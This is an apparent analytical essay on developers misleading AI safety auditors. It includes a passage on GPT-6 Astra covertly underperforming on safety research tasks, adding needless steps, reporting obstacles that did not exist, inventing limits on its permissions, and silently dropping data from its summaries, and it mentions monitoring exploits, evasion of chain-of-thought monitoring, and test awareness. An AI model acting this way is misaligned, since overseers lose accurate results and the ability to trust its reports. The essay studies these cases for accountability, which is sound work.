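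Readers learned that much only because Anthropic, which had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it, allowed it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments, none of which altered a conclusion. That is good reason to trust this review, but the veto could have kept it from being published at all. If Anthropic had used it, the public would probably have seen only the company's own account of the monitoring. METR expected different terms for its later work.

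By November METR had better terms and more material to review. Anthropic gave it a private version of the risk report and extensive internal data for a study of AI-accelerated research at the company. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But METR also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

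METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes much of the evidence as open to several plausible interpretations, and reports that both METR and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain what to make of it. The disagreement should therefore not be treated as a sign of dishonesty. However, outsiders cannot judge it for themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were difficult even to describe without revealing what they covered.

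Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, McCandlish justified the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them might show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concerned METR. The second reason is a good one if the details are as useful as Anthropic believes. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and although METR's table shows where the gaps are, an outsider cannot tell how much each reason influenced a particular redaction.

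The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR's joint exercise with Redwood Research at OpenAI ran from 21 July to 11 August. The evaluators found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring, and a possible way for OpenAI's Codex coding agents to escape security restrictions and act with the user's full permissions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators had agreed that OpenAI could redact sensitive information and that they could not independently disclose whether it had done so.

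OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. A quick reader of the summary could easily mistake OpenAI's assurance for a finding by METR and Redwood. The summary appeared on 22 October and described the monitoring system as it stood on 21 July. OpenAI was already expanding the system during the visit, so the findings were partly out of date by October, and outsiders could not determine whether the system had improved or worsened.

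### Evidence distorted by the model

A model can distort the evidence about itself without its developer intending it. In its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that its models may recognise tests more often than its researchers believe, and that a model could "sandbag", or underperform on purpose, during a test of dangerous capabilities. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* relays two possible motives from the report. A model might underperform because it is reluctant to behave dishonestly even in a test, or it might do so to improve its chances of deployment or reduce the monitoring it faces. Anthropic added that people could also instruct a model to underperform. A developer that did this before an audit would itself be deceiving the auditors.

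The best-documented example of unintended distortion comes from OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published on 4 November 2026 and quoted at length in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. OpenAI's researchers noticed that when GPT-6 Astra worked on safety research, it added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused. One project, meant to test whether models sabotage work, stalled for days until the researchers switched to another model.

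To measure the effect, OpenAI built pairs of coding tasks with technically identical code, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report. The researchers changed only the names of variables and functions, the comments and the documentation, so that one task looked like safety research and the other like research to make models more capable. Graded against a hidden checklist, Astra completed about 10% of the items on the safety versions and 16% on the capabilities versions. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

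OpenAI then removed certain runs to see what accounted for the difference. Models like Astra write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. OpenAI searched this text for refusals, decisions to withhold help and expressions of doubt.

| Runs included | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 |
| Excluding open refusals | 5 |
| Also excluding runs with a stated decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
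| Also excluding runs with even a brief ethical doubt | 0.75 |

The small drop from 5 to 4.7 is a concern for anyone who relies on monitoring, because a monitor that looked for a stated decision to withhold help would have missed nearly all of the effect. OpenAI's misalignment monitors did mostly miss it. Ethical doubt was a much better warning sign. That doesn't prove the doubts caused the poor work, because removing the runs with ethical doubts may also have removed the tasks that looked most dangerous.

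OpenAI also found the behaviour in its employees' everyday use of Codex. Astra's reasoning contained an explicit decision to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25% of safety and alignment requests, compared with 0.11% of capabilities requests. OpenAI thinks the true rate may be higher, because most of the experimental gap came from runs whose reasoning contained no such decision.

Some cases closely resemble misconduct by a human researcher. Astra filtered samples out of a safety evaluation without properly explaining why. When asked to export data that included a grading model's reasoning, it left the reasoning out and did not mention the omission in its summary. A scientist who knowingly dropped samples and so misrepresented the results would be falsifying the research record under the HHS rule. A researcher unaware of what Astra had left out could pass the result to an auditor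 in good faith and, if asked whether anyone had excluded any results, honestly say no. The auditor would still have the same defective record as if someone had lied.

The errors would also tend to favour the developer. A safeguard looks stronger than it is if the model attacking it does poor work, and a model looks less dangerous than it is if it holds back in a test of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's experiment measured neither effect directly, because its matched tasks were coding problems, but the company warned that covert underperformance could lead researchers to think a technique doesn't work or to misjudge a model's abilities.

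OpenAI has not established the cause. The gap grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for results a grader rates highly. In some tests, one of OpenAI's automated graders rated covert underperformance above open refusal and full completion of the task. Separately, a set of training examples made the model more likely to invent limits on its permissions. When researchers subtracted the effect of those examples from the finished model, the gap vanished, but other experiments did not show that the examples alone explained it.

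OpenAI's simplest explanation is excessive caution, which fits its finding that telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half. It found no evidence that Astra was trying to hide its abilities, influence decisions about its release or strategically obstruct safety research, though it couldn't exclude motives that never appeared in the reasoning text. An OpenAI employee quoted by Mowshowitz described the model as uncomfortable with tasks such as training other models to bypass safeguards. The AI researcher Neel Nanda replied that an aligned model would have told the user it did not want to help. Nanda's point matters more to an auditor than the motive does, because an auditor can see that evidence is missing when a model openly refuses, while covert underperformance produces a false result.

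**Test awareness** is a more general problem. It affects how a model behaves when its own conduct is being examined, rather than how well it works for researchers. In March, METR warned that test awareness might have weakened Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but its confidence rested partly on the model having been in public use for weeks without a major incident. An auditor who must decide before a model's release can't rely on such a record.

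The problem appears to be growing. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), Britain's AISI found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. It was also more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. It did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but if it recognised more of them as tests, its similar scores are weaker evidence of alignment.

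Test awareness doesn't always make a model look safer. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reasoned about how someone might be testing or grading them. To the researchers' surprise, these models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The models' beliefs about what a test was measuring partly explained the difference. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to behave better in real use. This evidence supports a developer's claim that one model behaves better than another more strongly than it supports a claim that a model misbehaves in an exact percentage of cases.

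### When the developer becomes responsible

A developer becomes responsible for misleading an auditor when it knows its model has distorted a test in a way that could change the auditor's conclusion, but presents the affected results without disclosing this. The distortion alone doesn't make the developer dishonest. A developer that refuses to investigate clear warnings is nearly as responsible, because it is indifferent to a known risk.

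The dates of the Astra case show why the exact moment is hard to determine. IT之家 reports that OpenAI first noticed the behaviour on 20 August, when some of its researchers complained. At that point it could still have had an innocent explanation, such as the model being bad at certain kinds of task or the researchers being unlucky. The matched tests then measured the suspected behaviour, and OpenAI published on 4 November, eleven weeks after the first complaints.

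Taking that long to inform the public is defensible, because a hurried announcement could have been wrong and the experiments made the final account far more useful. But people outside OpenAI were already using the model for similar work. In September a user who works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, complained that Astra put subtle mistakes into material for the institute but not into work for a youth arts charity. This was one person's impression, and the user struggled to describe it precisely. Still, an early warning might have led others to check safety work they had done with Astra.

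The case for delaying disclosure is much weaker for an auditor. An auditor works under a confidentiality agreement and can handle a preliminary finding, so a short note would have been enough: "Several researchers report unexplained poor performance on safety tasks. We are investigating." That would have let the auditor rerun an important test with a different model or postpone a conclusion. Telling the auditor privately would also have addressed Anthropic's worry that published weaknesses could end up in a future model's training data.

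Such a note is still needed after the auditor's visit ends. METR and Redwood finished their visit to OpenAI nine days before the company noticed Astra's behaviour, and their summary came out two months after that discovery. They were assessing the monitoring system as it stood in July, so the later discovery could not make their findings false. But evidence that a company's monitors had largely missed a whole kind of misbehaviour would matter to anyone judging more broadly how well that company can supervise its agents. A developer that learns of such evidence while the auditor is still writing should share it before the auditor publishes.

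A general warning is enough only while the developer knows nothing more specific. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". That wording is reasonable for an uncertain risk. But if a company had already measured a large difference between its model's behaviour in tests and in real use, the same wording would be a half-truth, because it would present a known fact as a possibility. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra is better in this respect because it names specific ways in which the model is worse than an earlier one.

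A duty to disclose only known problems again gives developers a reason not to look for them. OpenAI exposed itself to severe criticism by running the tests. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute took the results as a sign that the company has "no idea what's going on in there". A less careful company could have treated the complaints as ordinary software trouble and had nothing to disclose. But since OpenAI published its results, other developers can no longer plausibly claim that the problem was unforeseeable. A developer that relies on its own model to run or grade safety tests should now be able to show that it checked for covert underperformance, or tell the auditor that it didn't.

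Responsibility is clearest when the developer keeps the distortion because it is useful. If a company discovered that one of its graders was teaching a model to do poor work on dangerous-capability tests, and left the grader in place because the results made release easier, that choice would be gaming, even though the company had not planned the behaviour. There is no evidence of this in OpenAI's investigation. OpenAI itself reported the suspect grader, and is developing new tests and monitors for covert underperformance.

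A company can also be selective about which distortions it reports. It has a strong incentive to publish a finding that its models behave better in real use than in tests, and much less incentive to publish the reverse. If it reports only the errors that made its model look worse than it is, the auditor will form too favourable a view even if each disclosure is accurate.

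## Is the harm done to the audit or to the users?

When a developer deceives its auditor, the audit becomes unreliable immediately (process harm), but users may never be injured (downstream harm). For example, a developer might hide a failed test of its weapons filter and get caught before release, or it might release the model and nobody exploits the weakness. Two people could agree that the developer lied but disagree about how serious the lie was, if one values the audit in itself and the other values it only for the injuries it prevents.

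### Three views of the harm

On the process view, the wrong is complete as soon as the developer deceives the auditor. The main argument is that many people rely on the same audit. Brundage and colleagues expect businesses and government agencies to use it instead of evaluating the model themselves, and insurers to use it to decide what to cover. A business that adopts an audited model could also cite the audit later as evidence that it took reasonable care. A developer that fools the auditor misleads all of them and gives them a reason to doubt the next model that passes, which may come from an honest competitor.

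In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof showed that this kind of doubt can stop all trade in a market. In his model of the used-car market, owners know how good their cars are and buyers do not. Quality varies evenly from 0 to 2, and each unit of quality is worth $1 to an owner and $1.50 to a buyer. Owners sell only the cars they value at less than the going price. If the price is $1, the cars on sale have an average quality of 0.5, which is worth 75 cents to a buyer, so nobody buys. The same happens at every other price, so no cars are sold even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest business it drives away as well as the money that cheated buyers lose.

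The market for advanced AI is unlikely to collapse so completely, because it has a few well-known sellers, and a customer who distrusts one can still trust another. But the customer may also lose faith in the auditor, which may have examined several companies, as METR did in its four-company pilot. The process view also has some support in criminal law. *Punishment for Criminal Attempts* (Bittner, 2020) describes a trend towards early intervention, in which a substantial number of crimes require only that a person has started to carry out a criminal intention.

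On the downstream view, an audit is only a means of preventing injuries, so how serious a deception is should depend on the injuries it causes. Nobody would pay to have a weapons filter checked if its failure could not hurt anyone. A lie that leads to deaths is therefore far worse than one that leads to no harm, and the victims have the best claim to a remedy. US negligence law already treats a careless person who hurts someone differently from an equally careless person who hurts nobody. The downstream view also guards against auditors' self-interest, since they might be tempted to treat any breach of their own procedures as serious.

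On the mixed view, the deception makes the developer liable, the risk it created sets the grade of the offence, and any actual injury adds to the penalty and determines the compensation. Road traffic law works in roughly this way. *‘Abstract Endangerment’, Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation* (Duff and Marshall, 2015) describes two German offences. Driving while unfit through drink carries up to one year in prison, even if nobody was nearby. The maximum rises to five years if the driver endangers a particular person or valuable property, whether or not there is a crash.

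### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 models are unsafe, and that when no developer deceives the auditor, the audit catches 80% of the unsafe models and wrongly fails 5% of the safe ones. It then passes 20 unsafe models and 855 safe ones, so 2.3% of the models that pass (20/875) are unsafe. Now suppose that some developers of unsafe models deceive the auditor and always succeed.

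| Developers of unsafe models who deceive | Models that pass | Unsafe models among them | Chance that a passed model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 875 | 20 | 2.3% |
| Half | 915 | 60 | 6.6% |
| All | 955 | 100 | 10.5% |

The general formula is:

P(unsafe | pass) = u(1 − c(1 − d)) / [u(1 − c(1 − d)) + (1 − u)(1 − f)]

Here u is the share of models that are unsafe, c is the share of unsafe models that an honest audit catches, f is the share of safe models that it wrongly fails, and d is the share of unsafe developers who deceive the auditor.

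If all the unsafe developers deceive, a model that passes the audit is slightly more likely to be unsafe than one picked at random, which is unsafe with probability 10%. This is because the audit no longer stops any unsafe models but still wrongly fails 45 safe ones. With these numbers, a pass becomes worse than no information once about 94% of the unsafe developers deceive (the point at which c(1 − d) equals f).

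The difference between 10% and 10.5% is small. The damage is much greater if people don't know about the deception and still take a pass to mean a 2.3% risk, when the true risk is more than four times as high. A hospital might drop its own checks because the model had passed. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) makes a similar argument about the European Union's security rules for digital products, which it predicts AI-driven attackers will undermine. It calls a safety mark that no longer tracks quality "worse than none", because the mark moves risk to the buyers who are least able to see it. Buyers who trust such a mark would be equally exposed even if the makers had not lied.

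Who pays for the deception depends on what buyers know. If each model has one buyer and an unsafe model costs its buyer $1 million, then deception by half the unsafe developers adds $40 million in losses, because 40 more unsafe models reach buyers than under an honest audit. If the buyers suspect nothing, they bear all of it. If they know how common deception is but can't tell who is lying, they will demand a discount on every model that passes, and the deception raises that discount from about $23,000 to about $66,000. Since 855 of the 915 models that pass are safe, the makers of safe models bear about $36.5 million of the extra $40 million.

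Deception also gives honest developers less reason to seek an audit. If no developers deceive the auditor, a pass lowers the buyer's estimate of the risk from 10% to 2.3%. If half the unsafe developers do, it lowers the estimate only to 6.6%, so the pass is worth less than half as much. Akerlof described the same weakness in markets where buyers judge a product by the average quality of its group, which means most of the reward for good quality goes to the group rather than the seller who provided it. Brundage and colleagues worry about this in AI even when auditors aren't deceived, because a careless developer can make similar claims to a careful one while spending less on precautions.

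Researchers are beginning to study how people behave in such a market. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) has participants choose among good and bad AI systems, and varies whether they can see what share are bad. Some of the bad systems score as well as the good ones in outside tests, as does a model whose developer has fooled the auditor.

The example also shows a weakness in the process view. If just one of the 100 unsafe developers deceives the auditor, the chance that a passed model is unsafe rises by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the damage any one lie does to the shared signal looks trivial. Duff and Marshall discuss the same difficulty with river pollution. One household's rubbish endangers nobody, but everyone's rubbish together threatens public health, and they think a government can reasonably forbid all of it. The difficulty is smaller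 in AI because there are so few leading developers that a single lie could affect a large share of the market.

### Four cases and an invented log

Suppose a developer's weapons filter fails an internal test, and the developer does not know whether the filter or the test is at fault. The developer hides the result, and the auditor passes the filter. The filter may be safe or unsafe, and somebody may discover the lie before or after release. The last row of the table covers the invented log discussed earlier, which supports a true claim that the developer has good reason to believe.

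| What happened | Process view | Downstream view | Mixed view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe model, lie found before release | Full wrong | No injury, so almost no wrong | Liable, graded by the risk the developer took |
| Unsafe model, lie found before release | Full wrong | No injury, so almost no wrong | Liable, with the same grade |
| Safe model, lie found after release | Full wrong | At most, what customers overpaid | Liable, with the same grade, and owes customers what they overpaid |
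| Unsafe model, lie found after release | Full wrong | As grave as the injuries that followed | Liable, with a higher grade for endangering users, and owes more for any injury |
| True claim, invented log | Full wrong | No wrong | Liable, with the lowest grade |

The downstream view gives a poor result when someone finds the lie before release. If the developer faces no penalty because nobody was hurt, it can lie, wait to see whether the auditor notices, and tell the truth if caught. A better auditor would catch more lies before release, so more liars would escape penalty. A supporter could reasonably answer that an unsafe model is dangerous even before it hurts anyone, and that this danger should count too. Duff and Marshall include the creation of danger in their own version of the principle that the law should punish harmful conduct. But once the seriousness of the lie depends on risk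 as well as injury, the downstream view differs little from the mixed one.

The process view has the opposite problem, because it gives the same answer in every row. Its supporters could say that a lie found after release is worse, since more people have relied on the audit for longer. That would distinguish early discovery from late, but not a safe model from an unsafe one.

Under the mixed view, the first two cases receive the same grade because in both the developer knew the same things and took the risk that the failed test was right. If the grade depended on the true state of the filter, a developer could hide every bad result and hope that some were false alarms. Duff and Marshall's example supports this, since a driver who takes a blind corner on the wrong side of the road has driven dangerously even if no car was coming. The higher grade in the fourth case follows the German model,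 in which the offence becomes more serious when a particular person is in danger. This brings some luck back into the grading, and a stricter version of the mixed view would leave it out.

The invented log is the hardest case for anyone who thinks an audit's only purpose is to prevent injury. The filter works, the conclusion is correct, and users are as safe as they would have been if staff had run the test. The worked example even counts slightly against the process view. If every developer of a safe model deceived the auditor and no developer of an unsafe one did, the audit would no longer fail any safe models, and the chance that a passed model was unsafe would drop from 2.3% to 2.2%.

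An auditor can't permit only the harmless lies. Duff and Marshall consider a speed limit with an exception for anyone who can safely exceed it, and reject it because overconfident drivers would think the exception applied to them. A rule letting developers invent a log when the claim it supports is true would have the same defect. A developer that has not run the test has less reason than it thinks to be sure of the result, and a developer with an unsafe model could use the same excuse. Duff and Marshall also defend rules whose only purpose is to check that people are obeying other rules, such as the duty to show a driving licence on request. Driving without carrying the licence endangers nobody, but the duty makes the system easier to enforce, and people ought to comply if the burden is reasonable.

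Duff and Marshall's argument depends on a legitimate legal rule that people have a duty to obey. The White House Accord has no legal force, so it doesn't create one. The objection to inventing a log for a voluntary audit therefore has to rest on the ordinary wrong of deceiving someone who asked for evidence. That is enough to condemn it, but it makes a weaker case for criminal punishment than their argument would.

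### Luck, proportion and trivial errors

Suppose two developers hide the same failed filter test from auditors for the same reason. A criminal exploits the flaw in one developer's filter and kills several people, while nobody ever finds the flaw in the other's. If the seriousness of the misrepresentation depends on the injury that results, the developer whose filter was exploited has done something far worse, even though the two cases differ only in what someone else did.

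The philosopher Thomas Nagel called this moral luck, meaning that people judge someone partly for things that the person could not control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) explains that this conflicts with a principle most people find obvious, that we can be morally judged only for what is under our control. Yet people blame a murderer more than someone who shot at a person and missed. Enoch, in *Luck Between Morality, Law, and Justice*, accepts the principle and argues that if there is no moral luck, there should be no legal luck either. By that reasoning, neither developer should receive a heavier penalty than the other.

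The economist David Friedman replies in *Moral Luck* that courts know too little about what each defendant did, so the outcome serves as evidence. A drunk driver who narrowly missed a child may have been a little less drunk, or a little more careful, than one who hit a child. This argument is weaker for an AI developer, whose test results and messages may show exactly what it knew and when. It also works badly when the injury depends mostly on whether a criminal happened to find the flaw.

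Another reply separates how much someone is responsible for from how blameworthy they are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Zimmerman holds that a successful murderer is responsible for a death and a failed one is not, although the two may be equally blameworthy. In an audit, this distinction justifies requiring the unlucky developer to compensate the victims without judging it more blameworthy than the lucky one. It doesn't justify a heavier punishment, which is the part of the mixed view most vulnerable to Enoch's argument.

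Duff, in *Whose Luck Is It Anyway?*, defends punishing careless drivers more heavily when they kill someone, but he wants the increase to be modest. Under the English law he discusses, careless driving brings a fine, while causing death by careless driving can bring five years in prison. Duff thinks killing someone is worse than endangering them, and that the law should mark the difference. But he argues that a careless driver did not want to hurt anyone, so a court should presume the driver was immediately distressed by the death. The sentence then needs only to confirm that response, and he considers a jump from a fine to five years far too large.

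Duff separates endangerment, where the risk is a side effect, from an attack, where someone intends the harm. A developer that lies to its auditor attacks the audit, because it intends the auditor to reach an unsupported conclusion, but it usually only endangers the users, since it hopes nobody will get hurt. If the users were only endangered, their injuries should add only modestly to the penalty. However, Duff's argument is about negligent people, and he warns against assuming that it applies to more culpable ones. It fits a manager who signed a false statement without checking much better than one who knew about a hole in a weapons filter and hid it, and a larger increase could be fair in the second case.

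The process view largely avoids making blame depend on who happens to get injured, but whether the auditor believes a lie can also be a matter of luck. If blame should depend only on what the developer controlled, a lie that the auditor sees through deserves the same response as one that succeeds. The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law, prescribes the same punishment for attempting some offences as for completing them. A rule against misleading auditors could also cover attempts, as the SEC's rule for financial audits already does.

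The process view makes it harder to achieve **proportionality**, the principle that a penalty should fit the seriousness of the wrong. One option is to measure seriousness by how many people relied on the audit, but then a lie about a popular chatbot's ability to explain tax forms might count as worse than a lie about a specialised biology model, whose few users could do far more damage. Grading by risk avoids this problem. Somebody has to estimate the risk, which is a real drawback, but courts and regulators already make such estimates when they judge how dangerous someone's driving was.

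Critics of the process view also worry that if any false entry damages the audit, a developer could be punished for a trivial error, such as a wrong date in a test log. The requirement that a false statement be material excludes most of these errors, since a wrong date rarely changes an auditor's conclusion. Duff and Marshall add that a rule must not burden people unreasonably. They also argue that a good reason to treat a breach as a crime may still be outweighed by the merits of a lighter penalty outside the criminal courts, such as the ones Germany uses for minor regulatory breaches. And they cite a provision of the Model Penal Code that has courts dismiss a prosecution if the conduct neither caused nor threatened the harm the law is meant to prevent.

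These limits work better for honest mistakes than for a small deliberate lie by a senior manager. Such a lie is material because it casts doubt on the manager's other statements. A light penalty and a closer look at those statements would be a proportionate response.

### Proving that a lie caused an injury

An injured user who blames a deceptive developer has to show that an honest audit would have prevented the injury. In the worked example, an honest audit would still have missed 20% of unsafe models, so there is an 80% chance that it would have failed the unsafe model that hurt the user. That would satisfy a court that asks whether the lie more likely than not led to the injury, provided that the developer would have held back a model that failed, which the Accord does not require.

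The answer is very different if the audit is weaker. Suppose an honest audit catches only 40% of unsafe models. The deception is then responsible for 40% of the injuries that these developers' models cause, but every victim could lose in court because, in each individual case, an honest audit would probably have missed the problem anyway. Auditors doing AAL-1 work spend only weeks on a single system, so a developer could plausibly argue that the auditors would never have found the fault. Victims would therefore find it hardest to prove that the deception harmed them where auditors are easiest to deceive.

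The injury must also come from the danger that the developer concealed. Duff makes this point about a law that punishes uninsured drivers more heavily if they cause a death. The driver would not have killed anyone by staying at home, but a lack of insurance does not make driving more dangerous, so the death is unrelated to what the driver did wrong. Similarly, a developer that lied about its weapons filter has not caused an injury from the model's bad medical advice, even if an honest audit would have kept the model off the market.

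The downstream view has a serious problem because it makes the whole penalty depend on an injury that a court may be unable to trace to the lie. Under the mixed view, proof of causation affects only the compensation and the addition to the penalty. Without that proof, the developer is still liable for the deception and the risk, both of which can be proved from its own records. Courts and regulators in other industries have handled the difficulty of proving causation in different ways, but these differences matter more for what a victim can recover than for whether the developer did wrong.

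### Catastrophic risks

Waiting for an injury makes the least sense when the injury could be a catastrophe. Suppose, again for illustration, that each lie about a weapons safeguard creates a one-in-1,000 chance of an attack that kills thousands of people. If 1,000 developers told such a lie, about 999 would face no penalty under the downstream view, and the remaining one could not compensate the victims. Brundage and colleagues observe that in many other industries independent oversight began only after a major disaster, and argue that AI needs more foresight.

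Someone who thinks the harm is done to users could propose fining each developer for the expected injury, meaning the size of the possible harm multiplied by its probability. Regulators would then not have to wait for an injury, but nobody knows the probability. A regulator could easily exaggerate a speculative danger and impose an enormous penalty for a minor lie, or accept a developer's assurance that the danger was negligible.

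Broad grades based on the subject of the lie would be more practical. A regulator doesn't need an exact probability of harm to know that a false statement about a biological weapons filter is more dangerous than one about how often a chatbot misspells names. Drink-driving law makes a similar compromise by setting a fixed alcohol limit instead of measuring how impaired each driver is. Duff and Marshall accept that such a limit will catch some people who could have driven safely, and think it justified if the burden on them is reasonable. The burden on an AI developer would be lighter, since a truthful developer would give up only the option of lying about its most dangerous systems.

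## How have courts and regulators measured the harm in other industries?

In other industries, governments can usually punish someone for deceiving a regulator or auditor without proving that the lie harmed anyone. Injury and financial loss matter more when a court or regulator sets the penalty or compensation. This is close to the mixed view, but the amounts have often depended on something other than the harm.

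Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests, Boeing misled the officials who set pilot training requirements, and the accounting firm Ernst & Young (EY) misled investigators about cheating on exams. At Wirecard, a German payments company, auditors received false confirmations of bank balances.

### The offences

Section 1001 of the US federal criminal code forbids knowingly and wilfully making a materially false statement, or concealing a material fact by a trick or scheme, in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. A statement or fact is material if it has a natural tendency to influence an official decision, and the official does not have to believe the statement.

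Section 371 forbids conspiracies to defraud the United States. "Defraud" has an unusually wide meaning here that covers obstructing a lawful government function by deceit as well as taking the government's money. If two employees agree to mislead an aircraft evaluator and one of them takes a step towards doing so, they have committed the offence even if the aircraft is safe. This is the closest general US criminal law comes to the process view.

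Section 303 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the SEC's Rule 13b2-2, which implements it, contain the ban described earlier on misleading the auditors of company accounts. Only the SEC can bring a civil case under section 303, so investors who lose money have to sue under another law. In Britain, section 501 of the Companies Act 2006 makes it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to knowingly or recklessly give an auditor information that is misleading, false or deceptive in a material particular. Negligence can breach the SEC rule but is not enough for the British offence, and neither requires a loss.

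| Law | Who is deceived | Must someone lose money? |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1001 (US) | The federal government | No |
| Section 371, defrauding the government (US) | The federal government | No |
| Wire fraud (US) | Usually the person whose money or property the liar wants | No, but the liar must be trying to obtain money or property |
| Section 303 and Rule 13b2-2 (US) | The auditor of a company's accounts | No |
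| Section 501 (UK) | The auditor of a company's accounts | No |
| Civil claim for deceit (US common law) | The person seeking compensation | Yes |

None of these laws fits a voluntary AI safety audit well. Brundage and colleagues want private bodies, both commercial and non-profit, to do most of the auditing. Lying to CAISI, which is part of the US government, could break section 1001. The same lie to a private evaluator normally would not, unless the evaluator's work fed into a federal decision. The laws that protect financial auditors would not usually apply either, because a safety evaluator does not audit the company's accounts.

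### Fraud without a loss

Lies told to private bodies can be wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Kousisis et al. v. United States* (2025) that the victim does not have to lose any money.

Stamatios Kousisis managed projects for Alpha Painting, which won work on a bridge and a railway station in Philadelphia. The contracts required Alpha to give part of the work to a disadvantaged business, and Kousisis promised to buy about $6.4 million of paint supplies from one called Markias. But Markias supplied no paint. Alpha's real suppliers sent their invoices to Markias, which added a few per cent and passed them on. Pennsylvania's transport department was satisfied with the painting, and Alpha made a gross profit of more than $20 million.

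Kousisis and Alpha argued that they had not defrauded the department because it got the paintwork it paid for. The Supreme Court replied that the wire fraud law does not mention loss, and that people still "obtain" money when they give something of equal value in return.

The Court also found that, in older fraud cases, the need to prove a loss depended on what the victim wanted. Most courts let a deceived buyer cancel a contract without showing any loss. The crime of false pretences was complete once the liar had obtained the property. In an 1840 case from Maine, a man traded away a horse by falsely claiming that it was a horse called "the Charley". He argued that his horse was just as good, but the court convicted him. A victim who sued for deceit, however, did have to prove a financial loss, because that claim was meant to compensate for one.

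This explains why the same lie can be a crime even though its victim is owed nothing. It also supports treating the invented log as a real wrong. A customer who pays for a properly tested model and gets an untested one that happens to be safe is in much the same position as the buyer of the horse.

The decision covers only schemes that aim to obtain money or property, not those that obtain it as a by-product. Tricking a government into granting a gaming licence is not wire fraud, since a licence is not the government's property in the relevant sense. An auditor who believes a developer's lie does not usually hand over money, so prosecutors in a wire fraud case would probably have to show that the developer lied to the auditor in order to get money from customers or investors. That would be easiest if a customer's contract required an honest audit, as Alpha's contracts required the use of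 a disadvantaged business. It would be much harder if the developer mainly wanted to avoid bad publicity or new regulation.

Loss mattered again when the trial court sentenced Kousisis. According to the Federalist Society, the court found a loss of between $9.5 million and $25 million, which added 20 levels under the federal sentencing guidelines. SCOTUSblog reports that Kousisis received 70 months in prison, while Alpha had to pay a $500,000 fine and give up its profits from the contracts. The appeal court upheld the convictions but rejected the loss figure. Ballotpedia's *Kousisis v. United States* quotes the appeal court commending the trial court for attempting the calculation in such a complex fraud and telling it to reconsider the matter.

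The loss was difficult to calculate because the department had received good paintwork but the fraud had defeated the programme. One could argue that the department lost nothing or that it lost the programme's whole value. A court sentencing a developer for inventing a test log would have the same problem if the model turned out to be safe.

### Volkswagen

In 2006, Volkswagen's engineers began designing a diesel engine for the US market. They found that they couldn't meet the new limits on nitrogen oxides with a car that enough people would want to buy. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* describes how they instead used software that recognised the published driving pattern of official emissions tests and turned on the full emissions controls. On the road, the software reduced the controls, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted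 amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States.

Volkswagen also lied to keep the software hidden. Regulators began asking questions when researchers at West Virginia University published road tests in March 2014 that didn't match the laboratory results. For more than 18 months, Volkswagen employees gave the regulators data and presentations that made the difference look like an innocent technical fault. An AI developer could do something similar if an outside evaluator found that its model behaved worse in real use than in tests, because such a gap can have many innocent explanations.

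Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 to three felonies, listed in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy*: conspiracy to defraud the United States, commit wire fraud and violate the Clean Air Act; obstruction of justice; and importing goods by means of false statements. None of these charges required prosecutors to show that the pollution had made anyone ill.

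| What Volkswagen agreed to pay in the US | Amount |
|---|---|
| Criminal penalty | $2.8 billion |
| Civil penalties for environmental, customs and financial violations | $1.5 billion |
| Settlement over cars with 2.0-litre engines (June 2016) | $14.7 billion |
| Settlement over cars with 3.0-litre engines (December 2016) | $1 billion |

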